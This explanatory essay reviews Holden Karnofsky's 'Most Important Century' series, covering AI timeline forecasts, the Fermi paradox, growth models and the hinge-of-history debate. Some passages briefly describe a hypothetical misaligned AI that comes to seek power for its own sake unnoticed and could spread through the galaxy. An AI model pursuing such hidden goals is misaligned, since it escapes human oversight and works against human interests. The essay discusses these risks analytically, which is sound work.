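# Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century": the case that advanced AI could make the long-run future very good or very bad

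## How Karnofsky came to the claim, and what it says (to mid-2021)

The "most important century" is the hypothesis that the twenty-first century could determine what sort of civilization fills the galaxy for billions of years, for better or worse, because people may soon build AI able to take over the work of scientific research. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for it in 2021 in eleven posts, plus appendices, on his blog Cold Takes. He published a roadmap, *"Most important century" series*, on 30 June and a summary page, *The "most important century" blog post series*, on 24 September.

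Karnofsky began his career by asking which charities do the most good per dollar. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities with strong evidence behind them, such as those that hand out deworming pills or malaria nets. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which takes more risks. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he says the move came from repeatedly asking whether he could also help more people, then animals in factory farms, then people who don't exist yet.

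Karnofsky resisted this conclusion for years. In *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of the posts, he says that the "wildness" of claims about the significance of our own time was probably the biggest single reason for his doubts. He also gives the objection he expects from readers, that the chance of living at such a moment seems infinitesimal and it seems much more likely that he has delusions of grandeur.

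Open Philanthropy's longtermist team, whose grants aim at the long-run future, was making large funding decisions based on the hypothesis but had no written case to give doubters. The reasoning was scattered across conversations, whiteboards and "Google Docs floating around". So the team began a project called worldview investigations, in which researchers wrote technical reports on the most important premises so that sceptics could challenge them. The reports were dense, and someone who had read one on economic growth and another on brains still couldn't easily see how they fitted together. Karnofsky wrote the series to put the whole argument in one place. He claims almost no originality for it, and traces much of his thinking to Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

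In the interview, Karnofsky says he isn't sure that a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century would justify much of the same spending, though others might argue that it would. He needs the probability to be substantial, which is why so much of the series is about forecasting.

### What the claim says

Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". His most recent example of such a change is the Industrial Revolution, so the term means a change on that scale or larger. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (August 2021), he describes one kind, which he names PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It may be one system or many together, with one AI writing papers, another checking them for errors and a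 third assigning the work. Karnofsky avoids the more common term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning software that matches people at virtually every mental task, because people have long argued over it and his case doesn't depend on AI that general. Software that could run a research programme would be enough, even if it lacked other human abilities.

Two possible successors to humanity recur in the series. Digital people are conscious persons who exist as software, so they could be copied, sped up or housed in virtual environments. Misaligned AI pursues objectives of its own that conflict with human interests. Karnofsky imagines, for example, a PASTA system whose training rewards it for advancing technology. Success often brings it control of more electric power, so it comes to seek electric power for its own sake, and nobody notices the difference until the system is quite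 powerful.

The claim has two senses. In the first, this is the century in which humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. Civilization might end, humans might become a small minority in a population of mostly digital people, or AI systems might spread through the galaxy on their own. In each case, the people alive beforehand have the last chance to shape how it happens. Karnofsky means the most important century for humans. He grants that the most important century for chimpanzees may have been one in which humans were first emerging, and that whatever comes after humanity may have a later one of its own.

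The second sense is larger and less likely. Whatever takes over builds highly stable civilizations, with fixed values, across the whole galaxy and for billions of years. If enough of this is locked in before 2100, this century would be the most important of all time for all intelligent life in the galaxy. Karnofsky calls it "very unclear" whether such a future would be good. He claims only that it could go many different ways and that people now have some chance to affect which way it goes.

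Karnofsky argues that humanity could eventually found a stable, galaxy-wide civilization, probably a digital one. This could happen far sooner than the 100,000 years a cautious person might allow, because a technology that copies or automates human minds would accelerate growth. He considers AI the most likely such technology and says the best available estimates point to its arrival this century. He responds to the objection that all this is too strange to believe by arguing that the present is already strange on any view.

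### The 2021 forecast

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In his post on the burden of proof, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he connects these estimates to the two senses of the claim. If transformative AI arrives, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans soon afterwards stop being the main force in events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create the stable galactic civilization. Multiplying two-thirds by these chances in turn gives about a third for the first sense and a sixth for the second. Karnofsky's own summary is 15% to 30%.

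In an appendix, Karnofsky lists the probabilities he could respect from somebody else: 10% to 50% for 2036, 25% to 75% for 2060, and one-third to 90% for 2100. He describes this as bounding the date rather than pinpointing it. Even the lowest probability for 2100, combined with his two 50% steps, gives about a one-in-twelve chance that the claim is true in the second sense.

### Biological anchors

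The estimate Karnofsky relied on most came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020. Her method, called "biological anchors", starts from how AI systems learn. A neural network is a web of adjustable connections that begins in a random state. It attempts a task, gets a signal about how it did, and changes its connections slightly, often over millions of attempts. Each attempt takes computation, which costs money. Cotra asked how much it would cost to train a network as big as a human brain to do the hardest things humans do, and when somebody could afford it.

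Karnofsky explains the cost in a summary for lay readers, a second post under the main title *Forecasting transformative AI*. He uses two quantities, the first of which is the size of the network. Cotra in effect equates each parameter (an adjustable number in a network) with one synapse (a connection between nerve cells). A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters, less than 0.2% of that. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would need a network ten times the size of the brain, in case artificial networks use their connections less efficiently.

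The second quantity is the length of the task. A million attempts at a piece of work lasting weeks take vastly more computing power than a million attempts at telling a cat from a dog. But some long tasks break up into short ones. A network that has learnt to add one good sentence to an unfinished essay can write the whole essay by doing so repeatedly, with no training on complete essays. Nobody knew whether scientific research breaks up in the same way, and the report's technical reviewers disputed this part of it more than any other.

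In the most demanding case, with a network ten times the size of a human brain and attempts that last days, weeks or months, training would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra projected that this cost would fall as hardware and software improve, and that the amount AI companies could spend would rise to $1 trillion and beyond. The forecast date is when companies could afford the training. She repeated the exercise under a range of assumptions and combined the results. One of the most conservative versions assumes that making transformative AI takes as much computation as all the animals in history have performed, which would in principle be enough to rerun natural selection. Even that version gave roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

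Karnofsky reports Cotra's combined result as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra, looking back in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, puts it at roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Karnofsky's own forecast is somewhat later than either. He suspected that the report's dates were, if anything, too late, but he lowered his probabilities because he accepted that a claim like this carries some burden of proof.

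The method's obvious weakness is that it treats computing power as the main obstacle, which Karnofsky thought it probably wasn't. Researchers might fail to find any way of giving an AI millions of tries at doing science, or a better algorithm might make most of the projected expense unnecessary. He pictured narrow systems spreading through the economy, attracting money and data and growing broader, until some combination of them could do research. He didn't expect anyone to build transformative AI by brute-force training on month-long tasks. When Cotra posted the draft, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux" and that it did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes that caveat and finds her estimate of it badly off.

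A cruder point holds despite most of these doubts. Cotra projects that over this century the world will go from having too little computing power to run even one brain-sized network to having more than is needed even on quite pessimistic estimates. That would leave decades to work on any other obstacles.

### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), leaves out nearly all of that detail. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year the field of AI began at Dartmouth, and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asks what odds this person should give of AGI being built in the years ahead.

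The oldest answer is the rule of succession, which Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Under this rule, each year is a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success, and every value of that chance is assumed to be equally likely at the outset. After n failures in a row, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years so far, the chance is 1/66 for the following year and about 20% by 2036.

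Davidson thought this much too high, because when n is zero the formula gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. In the simplest case, his fix amounts to replacing the 2 with a larger number. He chose 300 as a central value by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, which makes the chance 1/300 in the first year and about half within the first 300 years. With that value, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls to 4%.

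Davidson also counted trials in two ways that don't use calendar years. The central figure rises to 8% if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and to 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI systems. Both quantities were growing fast, so the coming years would contain many trials relative to the number that had already taken place. Davidson combined the three counts, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at a probability of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100. For 2060, Karnofsky cites a best guess of 13%.

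Davidson acknowledges that the inputs are highly subjective. His firmest result is the modest one that six decades of failure to build AGI are only weak evidence against success in the next two. To put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, someone would have to have believed before the research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Karnofsky describes Davidson's probabilities as lower than his own, "but not much lower". That is fair for 2036 but understates the gap for the later dates. Moving from Davidson's 13% for 2060 to Karnofsky's 50% requires evidence nearly seven times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Moving from 20% to two-thirds for 2100 requires evidence eight times as likely. Part of the gap is explained by AGI being harder to achieve than PASTA. The rest has to come from evidence about AI itself, which in 2021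 meant mainly biological anchors.

### The survey, and the missing field

The series also cites a 2017 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky reads the answers as a probability of about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, close to his own numbers. But Grace and colleagues asked a random subset a differently worded question, when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the median answer was about 2138 instead of about 2061. The median for automating AI research alone was about 2104, some four decades after machines were supposed to be better at every task, including AI research. Karnofsky concluded that the respondents hadn't thought very hard, and called the survey consistent with his forecast but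 perhaps not very informative.

A great deal therefore depended on Cotra's draft, and Karnofsky acknowledged in *AI Timelines* that no expert consensus supported or contradicted his claims, because there was no field of AI forecasting. The questions draw on machine learning, neuroscience, growth economics and philosophy, and don't belong to any one discipline. He did not want to leave them to AI researchers alone, which he compared to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also disclosed that many of the technical reports came from Open Philanthropy, the organisation he helped to run. Machine learning researchers had reviewed Cotra's report and academics who work on probability had reviewed Davidson's, in some cases with significant disagreement. A later outside exercise, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, judged his probabilities reasonable in light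 of the reports, which leaves open whether the reports were right.

Karnofsky agreed that the discussion of his hypothesis was small, homogeneous and insular, but he thought it wrong to wait until hundreds of experts had argued it out. Transformative AI might arrive as COVID-19 did, with the warning visible in the data well before any institution was ready to act on it. And someone who ignores every hypothesis that lacks a consensus will never be early to an important one. He added that if a devastating rebuttal existed, the surest way to draw it out was to make the hypothesis better known, though that is a stronger reason for publishing the idea than for spending money on it. These replies don't address the doubt that had held Karnofsky back for longest, which was that a claim that makes our own century so special is almost bound to be false.

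## The 2021 argument that every view of humanity's future is "wild"

Karnofsky began the series by addressing this doubt. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (July 2021), he grants that his position sounds absurd and argues that every alternative is absurd too.

Karnofsky starts from a timeline of the galaxy. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and as far as anyone can tell, nothing has yet spread across the Milky Way. But doing so looks feasible, because spacecraft could carry robots that mine other planets and build settlements there, powered by starlight. At the speed of a fast existing spaceship, they would reach the galaxy's outer edge in roughly 1.4 billion years, though Karnofsky thinks it would probably take far less time. The settlements could then last for billions of years. If this happens, people alive today are among the first of an enormous number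 of people, and the Sun is the one star, out of hundreds of billions, whose inhabitants filled the galaxy.

Someone might accept all this but dispute the dates. Expansion might take 500 years if AI stalls, about as long as has passed since the Scientific Revolution began, or 100,000 years if civilizations repeatedly fall and rise. Karnofsky calls this the "conservative" view and points out that it makes no visible difference to the timeline. On a chart 1,500 pixels wide that covers 15 billion years, each pixel represents 10 million years, so even a 100,000-year delay would take up only a hundredth of a pixel.

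The "skeptical" view is that neither humans nor anything descended from them will ever spread through the galaxy. Space settlement might be impossible, or impossible to sustain, or nobody might want it enough. Humanity might destroy itself, though if misaligned AI were the cause, the AI could spread through the galaxy instead. Aliens might get there first, but they have already had 13.8 billion years and on this timeline have only about 1.5 billion left. They might already be here and hiding, in which case they are leaving the energy of every visible star unused. Or all of this might be a simulation. Karnofsky thinks these possibilities add up to more than 50%, but he finds it wild to claim that they are overwhelmingly likely, because that takes great confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of future people or the behaviour of aliens.

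Karnofsky thinks humanity's descendants will probably never fill the galaxy, but he argues that any probability one gives to expansion has a wild implication. Giving it 20% means accepting the same chance that we live near the start of it, and lowering that to one in a million requires near-certainty about something nobody knows much about. A sceptic can reply that this near-certainty comes from how improbable it is that we would live so early, not from any knowledge of rockets or aliens. Karnofsky doesn't address that reply in the July post.

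### The empty galaxy

Karnofsky wouldn't find our situation wild if we lived in a crowded galaxy, with records showing that we came late, or in a world where space travel and computers seemed impossible. Instead, expansion seems feasible and the galaxy seems empty, and it's hard to see how both can be true. This is close to the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) write in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that even slow ships could cross the galaxy in something like 100 million years, about a hundredth of its age.

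Karnofsky favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, relying on Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). The number of civilizations is usually estimated with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by several factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, and by how long a civilization stays detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each. But suppose the chance of life starting on a suitable planet is either one in ten or one in a trillion trillion, and both are equally likely. The average of the two still predicts a galaxy full of life, even though there is a 50% chance that it's empty.

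Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used a range of values for every factor. The average number of civilizations in the galaxy was about 27 million, but the probability that we are alone in it was 52%. Accounting for the lack of alien sightings raised this probability to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on how strongly that lack counts as evidence. On this account, the improbable steps are probably ones our species has already taken, as Karnofsky's argument requires. However, the result doesn't show that we are alone, and it depends heavily on the origin of life, the factor with by far the widest range.

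Later work bears on that factor. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) compares how early life appeared on Earth with how long the planet stays habitable. Using a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived 4.2 billion years ago, Kipping finds odds of at least 10 to 1 that life starts quickly in Earth-like conditions, though such conditions may themselves be rare. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) reruns the 2018 model and counts humanity as evidence that civilizations can arise, which rules out the most extreme values. The estimated probability that we are alone in the observable universe fell from 26% to 2.4%. The probability that we are alone in the galaxy, which is what matters to Karnofsky, fell only from 48% to 32%.

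Mills and colleagues question the later steps, proposing that complex cells and animals appeared late because Earth's surface was inhospitable to them until then, and that something like humans was a fairly probable outcome. They don't claim to have disproved the older view that evolution required several wildly improbable steps. But if life starts easily and intelligence tends to follow, something else must explain the silence, possibly a barrier that we haven't reached yet. Karnofsky accepts this, and would treat signs of intelligent life elsewhere as a big reason to move away from his view, because whatever stopped the others would probably stop us too. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) still treats the puzzle as unresolved. Expansion therefore remains a real possibility, which is all Karnofsky needs here because he already puts the sceptical possibilities above 50%.

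### From an era to a century

The argument so far doesn't single out the twenty-first century. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* tries to narrow the period by looking at thousands of years instead of billions. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for only a couple of centuries, though this seems normal because it has done so for as long as anyone can remember. Karnofsky adapts a calculation from the blog Overcoming Bias to argue that this growth can't last for very many more centuries.

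Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size (1.02^8,200). Karnofsky calculates that the Milky Way has about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms by dividing a high estimate of its mass (4.5 × 10^12 suns at 2 × 10^30 kilograms each) by the mass of a hydrogen atom (1.67 × 10^−27 kilograms). Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time, even at the speed of light, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy.

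Growth therefore has to slow down, collapse in a catastrophe, or speed up and reach the limits sooner. At 100% a year, it would reach them within about 250 years. Whichever happens, this century is likely to be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time, since growth can continue at the present rate for only about 82 more centuries.

Some readers objected that value doesn't have to scale with matter, because people can keep finding better uses for the same atoms. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky agrees that this is conceivable and works out what it would take. He supposes that the best second of your life was worth as much as the world's annual output, and that one person for every atom in the galaxy lives a whole year of such seconds. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds (Karnofsky writes 10^8, a slip that changes the answer by only about a century), so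 with 10^70 atoms the total is 3 × 10^77 times today's world output. Growth of 2% a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years. For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years or so, each person's year would have to become 20 billion times more valuable.

This doesn't prove that growth must stop, and Karnofsky doesn't claim that it does. But someone who expects 2% growth for 10,000 years has to expect a galaxy changed beyond recognition, based on a trend that is about 200 years old. The objection weakens the calculation about atoms but leaves the conclusion mostly unchanged.

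Another common reaction was "call me in a few thousand years". Karnofsky replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would, because he expects far more people to live in the coming billions of years than in the next few generations. That explains why he cares about the era, but not why he singles out this century, which is only one of about 80 in it.

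### The burden of proof

In his post on the burden of proof, Karnofsky quantifies the suspicion that his claim is too wild to believe. Humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, depending on what counts as human, which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

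Karnofsky thinks this understates the present's significance, because for most of human history populations were tiny and technology barely advanced. He counts future centuries instead. If humanity launches a galactic civilization at some point in the next 100,000 years, each of those 1,000 centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which the launch happens. A 10% chance of a launch within 10,000 years gives the same figure per century.

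Karnofsky himself puts the chance that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%. He starts with his two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, then halves it once for the first sense of "most important" and again for the second.

Karnofsky describes these figures as roughly a hundred times higher than 1 in 1,000. Bayes' rule gives a more exact measure. It multiplies the odds on a claim by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Odds of 1 to 999 have to become 3 to 17 to reach 15%, or 3 to 7 to reach 30%.

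| Prior for this century | Bayes factor needed for 15% | Bayes factor needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 176 | about 430 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 17,600 | about 43,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 1.8 million | about 4.3 million |

The philosopher William MacAskill notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that a well-run randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that statisticians call a Bayes factor of 100 "decisive". Starting from 1 in 1,000, Karnofsky needs evidence equivalent to five or six such trials, all independent and pointing the same way, which is a lot to expect from forecasts but not absurd. Starting from 1 in 10 million, he needs the equivalent of thirteen or fourteen.

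The estimate depends heavily on the starting probability. Davidson's 20% for AGI by 2100, which uses almost no information about how AI works, falls to 5% after the same two halvings, which is still fifty times Karnofsky's prior. So a reader who thinks of this as one century among thousands will disagree with a reader who thinks of AI as a research effort a few decades old, even before either considers evidence about neural networks.

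### The hinge of history

MacAskill would start from a far lower probability. He takes the phrase "hinge of history" from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and measures influence by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it for later. He asks whether people alive today are among the very most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live. As a prior, he treats us as a random draw from all those people. If a trillion trillion are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill doesn't see how informal arguments about future events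 could be evidence that strong.

He adds that the claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but we still believe it when we see it dealt. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, the more likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, if you conclude that you live at the hinge of history, the more likely explanation is that your reasoning has gone wrong. Events close to us seem especially important, and people who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to overrate the danger. MacAskill cites Li Si, a philosopher of ancient China's Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to crush the feudal lords because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

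Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill assumes a vast future in defining the claim, when many people think we live at a hinge because we may not get one. If the number of people to come, N, is uncertain, the right prior is the average of 1/N across the possibilities, which can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last. A million of them are one in 7,700, so the prior is at least one in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion and falls inside Karnofsky's own range. But nearly all of that probability comes from futures in which everybody soon dies. It therefore supports the claim that humanity could end this century, and adds very little support for the claim about a galaxy settled for billions of years.

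Most of what is surprising about our position is that we seem to be early, which we can observe without any theory of AI. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, and nearly a tenth of them are alive now. If trillions upon trillions are still to come, being among the first hundred billion is already very surprising, and being in the most important century as well is only about ten times more so. Early people could plausibly matter more, since a small population on one planet can die out in ways that a civilization spread over many stars can't. Someone who treats us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live should sooner doubt that the vast future is coming, or suspect a simulation, than conclude that we are early and unimportant. Karnofsky includes both possibilities in his list of sceptical alternatives, which together already get more than half of his total probability.

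MacAskill allows a "major update" for our living on a single planet, and considers rapid growth the best argument against his view. He ends up thinking that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. He started from a prior of one in a million trillion, so this is a very large concession, and it leaves the low prior with little force against Karnofsky's argument. The suspicion of bias still counts against that argument, because the age of the galaxy does nothing to remove it, and it is a reason to be less confident in every judgement call Karnofsky makes.

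MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that knowledge is still growing, so we should expect our successors to be better placed to do good than we are. For example, an educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it. Mogensen replies that the line between spending and investing is unclear, because much of what past people could achieve came through their effects on us, and that may count as investment. The argument also works only if somebody is there to inherit the money, and if Karnofsky is anywhere near right about transformative AI by 2100, humans may no longer run the world by then.

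The two men disagree less about what to do than their probabilities suggest. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 post that preceded the paper, MacAskill thought it plausible that assigning even a 0.1% probability to living at the most influential time would justify putting significant resources into whatever would be best if it were true.

### Importance without a measure

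Another complaint is that the claim is too loose to test. Karnofsky never defines a measure of importance that could be used to compare this century with the fifteenth. He also says that if "most important century" turned out to be wrong for some reason, he would still think the general idea importantly right, which makes it hard to know what would refute him. He repeatedly tells readers how wild the claim is, which makes them less sceptical without giving them any evidence.

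This is a fair criticism of the presentation, but the larger of Karnofsky's two senses doesn't need a scale. If whatever takes over this century fixes the character of a galactic civilization for billions of years, later centuries can't undo it. Earlier centuries are harder to rule out, because they led to this one. Karnofsky answers that people in the past couldn't have predicted the effects of what they did, whereas people close to the transition have some chance of doing so. His answer defines importance as foreseeable influence, which is close to MacAskill's definition, and the series would have been clearer if he had begun there.

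Long chains of argument can also mislead, because each step can look plausible while the whole is unlikely. Vivid detail makes a story easier to believe even as it makes the story less probable. Doubters also tend to reject different steps, so a believer may notice that most people reject each particular objection and miss that most people reject the conclusion. Karnofsky at least states his steps and multiplies their probabilities. But two of those probabilities are a round 1/2, and replacing each with 1/4 gives 2/3 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 4%. Using Davidson's 20% instead of the 2/3 gives a little over 1%. Both figures are still far above 1 in 1,000, so this objection weakens the 15% to 30% estimate more than it weakens the hypothesis.

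The wildness argument alone doesn't answer the objection that an era can be special without this century being special. Karnofsky says that 100 years and 100,000 years are the same in the scheme of things. That is true for the history of the galaxy, but the thousandfold difference matters to somebody deciding what to do before 2100. MacAskill similarly says that growth may be a reason to place the most influential time in the next few millennia, but not in this part of them in particular. In *Which is the hingy-est century?* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen considers war a greater danger than AI and sees no strong reason to expect the decisive war in the next 50 to 100 years. He suggests that if the peace since 1945 lasts, the most important century may have been the twentieth, or the seventeenth or eighteenth in Britain.

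Even the arrival of transformative AI this century might not determine the long-run future, because other equally large revolutions could follow before anything became permanent. Karnofsky replies that AI could speed up research so much that this century would contain as much change as many ordinary centuries. That depends on what happens when machines do the research, which we can't infer from the galaxy's timeline.

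## The 2021 argument that automated research could fix a very good or very bad future

*The Duplicator* begins with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. Unlike a clone, which starts life as a baby, each copy has the original's skills and memories from the start. Each copy costs something to make, and there is no limit on the number. The biologist Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for co-inventing the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could have copies run every experiment she has no time for, while other copies learnt physics or computer science. The machine stands in for AI that can do research. Karnofsky uses it to argue that growth would keep accelerating if an economy could make minds as readily as it makes other goods.

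### The growth loop

Suppose two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the food supply, so two units become eight, which feed eight people. Each of those eight has an idea too, but good ideas are now harder to find, so each multiplies the supply by only 1.5. Together they still turn 8 units into 205 (8 × 1.5^8). That feeds 205 people with 205 ideas, and if each of those also multiplied the supply by 1.5, the next round would produce more than 10^38 units.

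Karnofsky also gives a less exaggerated version. A hundred people produce 100 units of output, every 10 units are enough to create one more copy of a person, and the group's ideas raise productivity by 5% a year. In the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each. Nothing dramatic happens for a while, and then the numbers become too large for his spreadsheet. This explosion depends on output increasing the population. When he makes the population grow exponentially regardless of output, the numbers stay within the spreadsheet's limits for about 1,000 years.

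Growth economists often describe the production of ideas with an equation:

dA/dt = δ·A^φ·L

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of minds doing research, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if new ones get harder because researchers find the easy things first.

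If better technology supports more minds, so that L rises in proportion to A^θ, then the growth rate of technology, which is dA/dt divided by A, is proportional to A^(φ+θ−1). Growth is steady if φ + θ is 1, and it accelerates as technology improves if the sum is above 1. With φ + θ at 1.5, for example, each doubling of technology takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 35 years, all the later ones together take about 85 more, and A reaches infinity in the equation after about 120 years.

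For most of history, more food meant more people. That changed with the demographic transition, when people in richer societies began to have fewer children. Extra output now raised incomes but not the population, so θ fell to around zero. If φ is below 1, technology can then keep growing steadily only if the number of researchers grows for some other reason. When that number grows at a rate n, technology's growth rate settles at n/(1 − φ).

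PASTA would restore the link, because a richer economy can buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them, without the twenty years it takes to raise a human researcher. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to technology, θ is 1, and any φ above zero makes growth accelerate. If discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates, θ has to be higher than 1 for growth to accelerate, which is possible because better technology also makes each computer cheaper.

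Karnofsky supports the theory with economic history. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a model of accelerating growth to the long-run record of the world economy. If the pattern continues, output becomes infinite sometime this century. Matter and energy would run out first, but before then the economy could double every year or even every month. However, growth has been roughly constant for the last couple of centuries, the period with the best data, which counts against the projection. The demographic transition accounts for this, but the projection then depends on how good that explanation is.

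Ben Garfinkel disputed the fit on the Effective Altruism Forum. The main alternative divides history into separate "growth modes": very slow before farming, faster after it, and much faster since the Industrial Revolution. The economist Robin Hanson modelled history this way in 2000. He found that if the next change resembles the earlier ones, the economy could move within a century to a mode in which it doubles every two weeks or less. Even if it doubled only every two years, the economy would be a million times larger after forty years.

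In an appendix on Cold Takes, Karnofsky concludes that a growth explosion is plausible on either reading of the past, though he thinks the growth-modes reading supports it somewhat less. That seems right, but there have been only two earlier transitions from which to predict a third. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects the next transition "sometime in the next few centuries", not necessarily this century.

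There is also a theoretical case for explosive growth, which doesn't depend on guesses about ancient output. Another of Davidson's reports for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, enough to double the world economy in less than three years. As Karnofsky summarises it, most mainstream growth models predict explosive growth if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods. Growth would start to accelerate before that point if automation moved faster than it has in the past. Karnofsky thinks automating research alone would be enough for explosive growth.

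In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky says that models with the full feedback loop predict acceleration "under plausible assumptions". On his summary page, he omits this condition and says that standard models imply an "economic singularity" from any technology that fully automates innovation. This claim is too strong, because the result depends on the values of φ and θ and on the automation being complete.

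### The last one percent

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky ranks full automation as the weakest point in the series. AI might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but then have to wait for a regulator. People might not trust it with certain tasks. Some experiments are slow no matter who runs them. If AI could do 99% of what research requires, the other 1% might hold up everything else.

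If a fraction h of the time research takes now stays at human speed and the rest goes s times faster, research as a whole goes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster, which can't exceed 1/h however large s becomes. The same formula applies to a computer program that only partly benefits from a faster chip.

| Share of research time left at human speed | Speed-up if the rest goes 100 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
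|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 50 times | 100 times |
| 10% | about 9 times | 10 times |
| 30% | about 3.3 times | about 3.3 times |

Karnofsky's argument can survive if 1% of research tasks can't be automated, because a hundredfold speed-up would still fit a century of research into a year. But those tasks may take far more than 1% of the time. If they are clinical trials, building work and waiting for permits, research might go only three times faster. Any fixed limit on the speed-up also stops the growth loop. Once human hours are the limit, extra AI researchers add nothing, and the economy gets a large one-off jump in the pace of research instead of growth that keeps accelerating.

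Karnofsky accepts nearly all of this. He agrees that his conclusions depend on extreme levels of automation and admits that he hasn't shown how AI could achieve them. He also says that the experts in the survey he cites may have pictured an AI almost as capable as the one he describes but much less consequential. So a forecast of "AI that does every task" might be right about the date but still be weak evidence about whether an explosion would follow.

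He replies that AI would have to automate only a few industries. AI systems that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes could build more of all of them and run more AI on the new computers. Energy, materials and computing power would then grow explosively even if hairdressing and law never changed. That growth alone could give a misaligned AI dangerous amounts of energy and materials. It could also lead to digital people if AI found a way to do most of neuroscience in simulation.

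The reply solves only part of the problem. Computer chips, mines and power plants involve some of the longest supply chains and slowest construction in the economy, and they too need permits, land and physical tests. Karnofsky's argument requires the whole cycle to run without waiting for people. He gives reasons to think each part could be automated but doesn't estimate how long one cycle would take.

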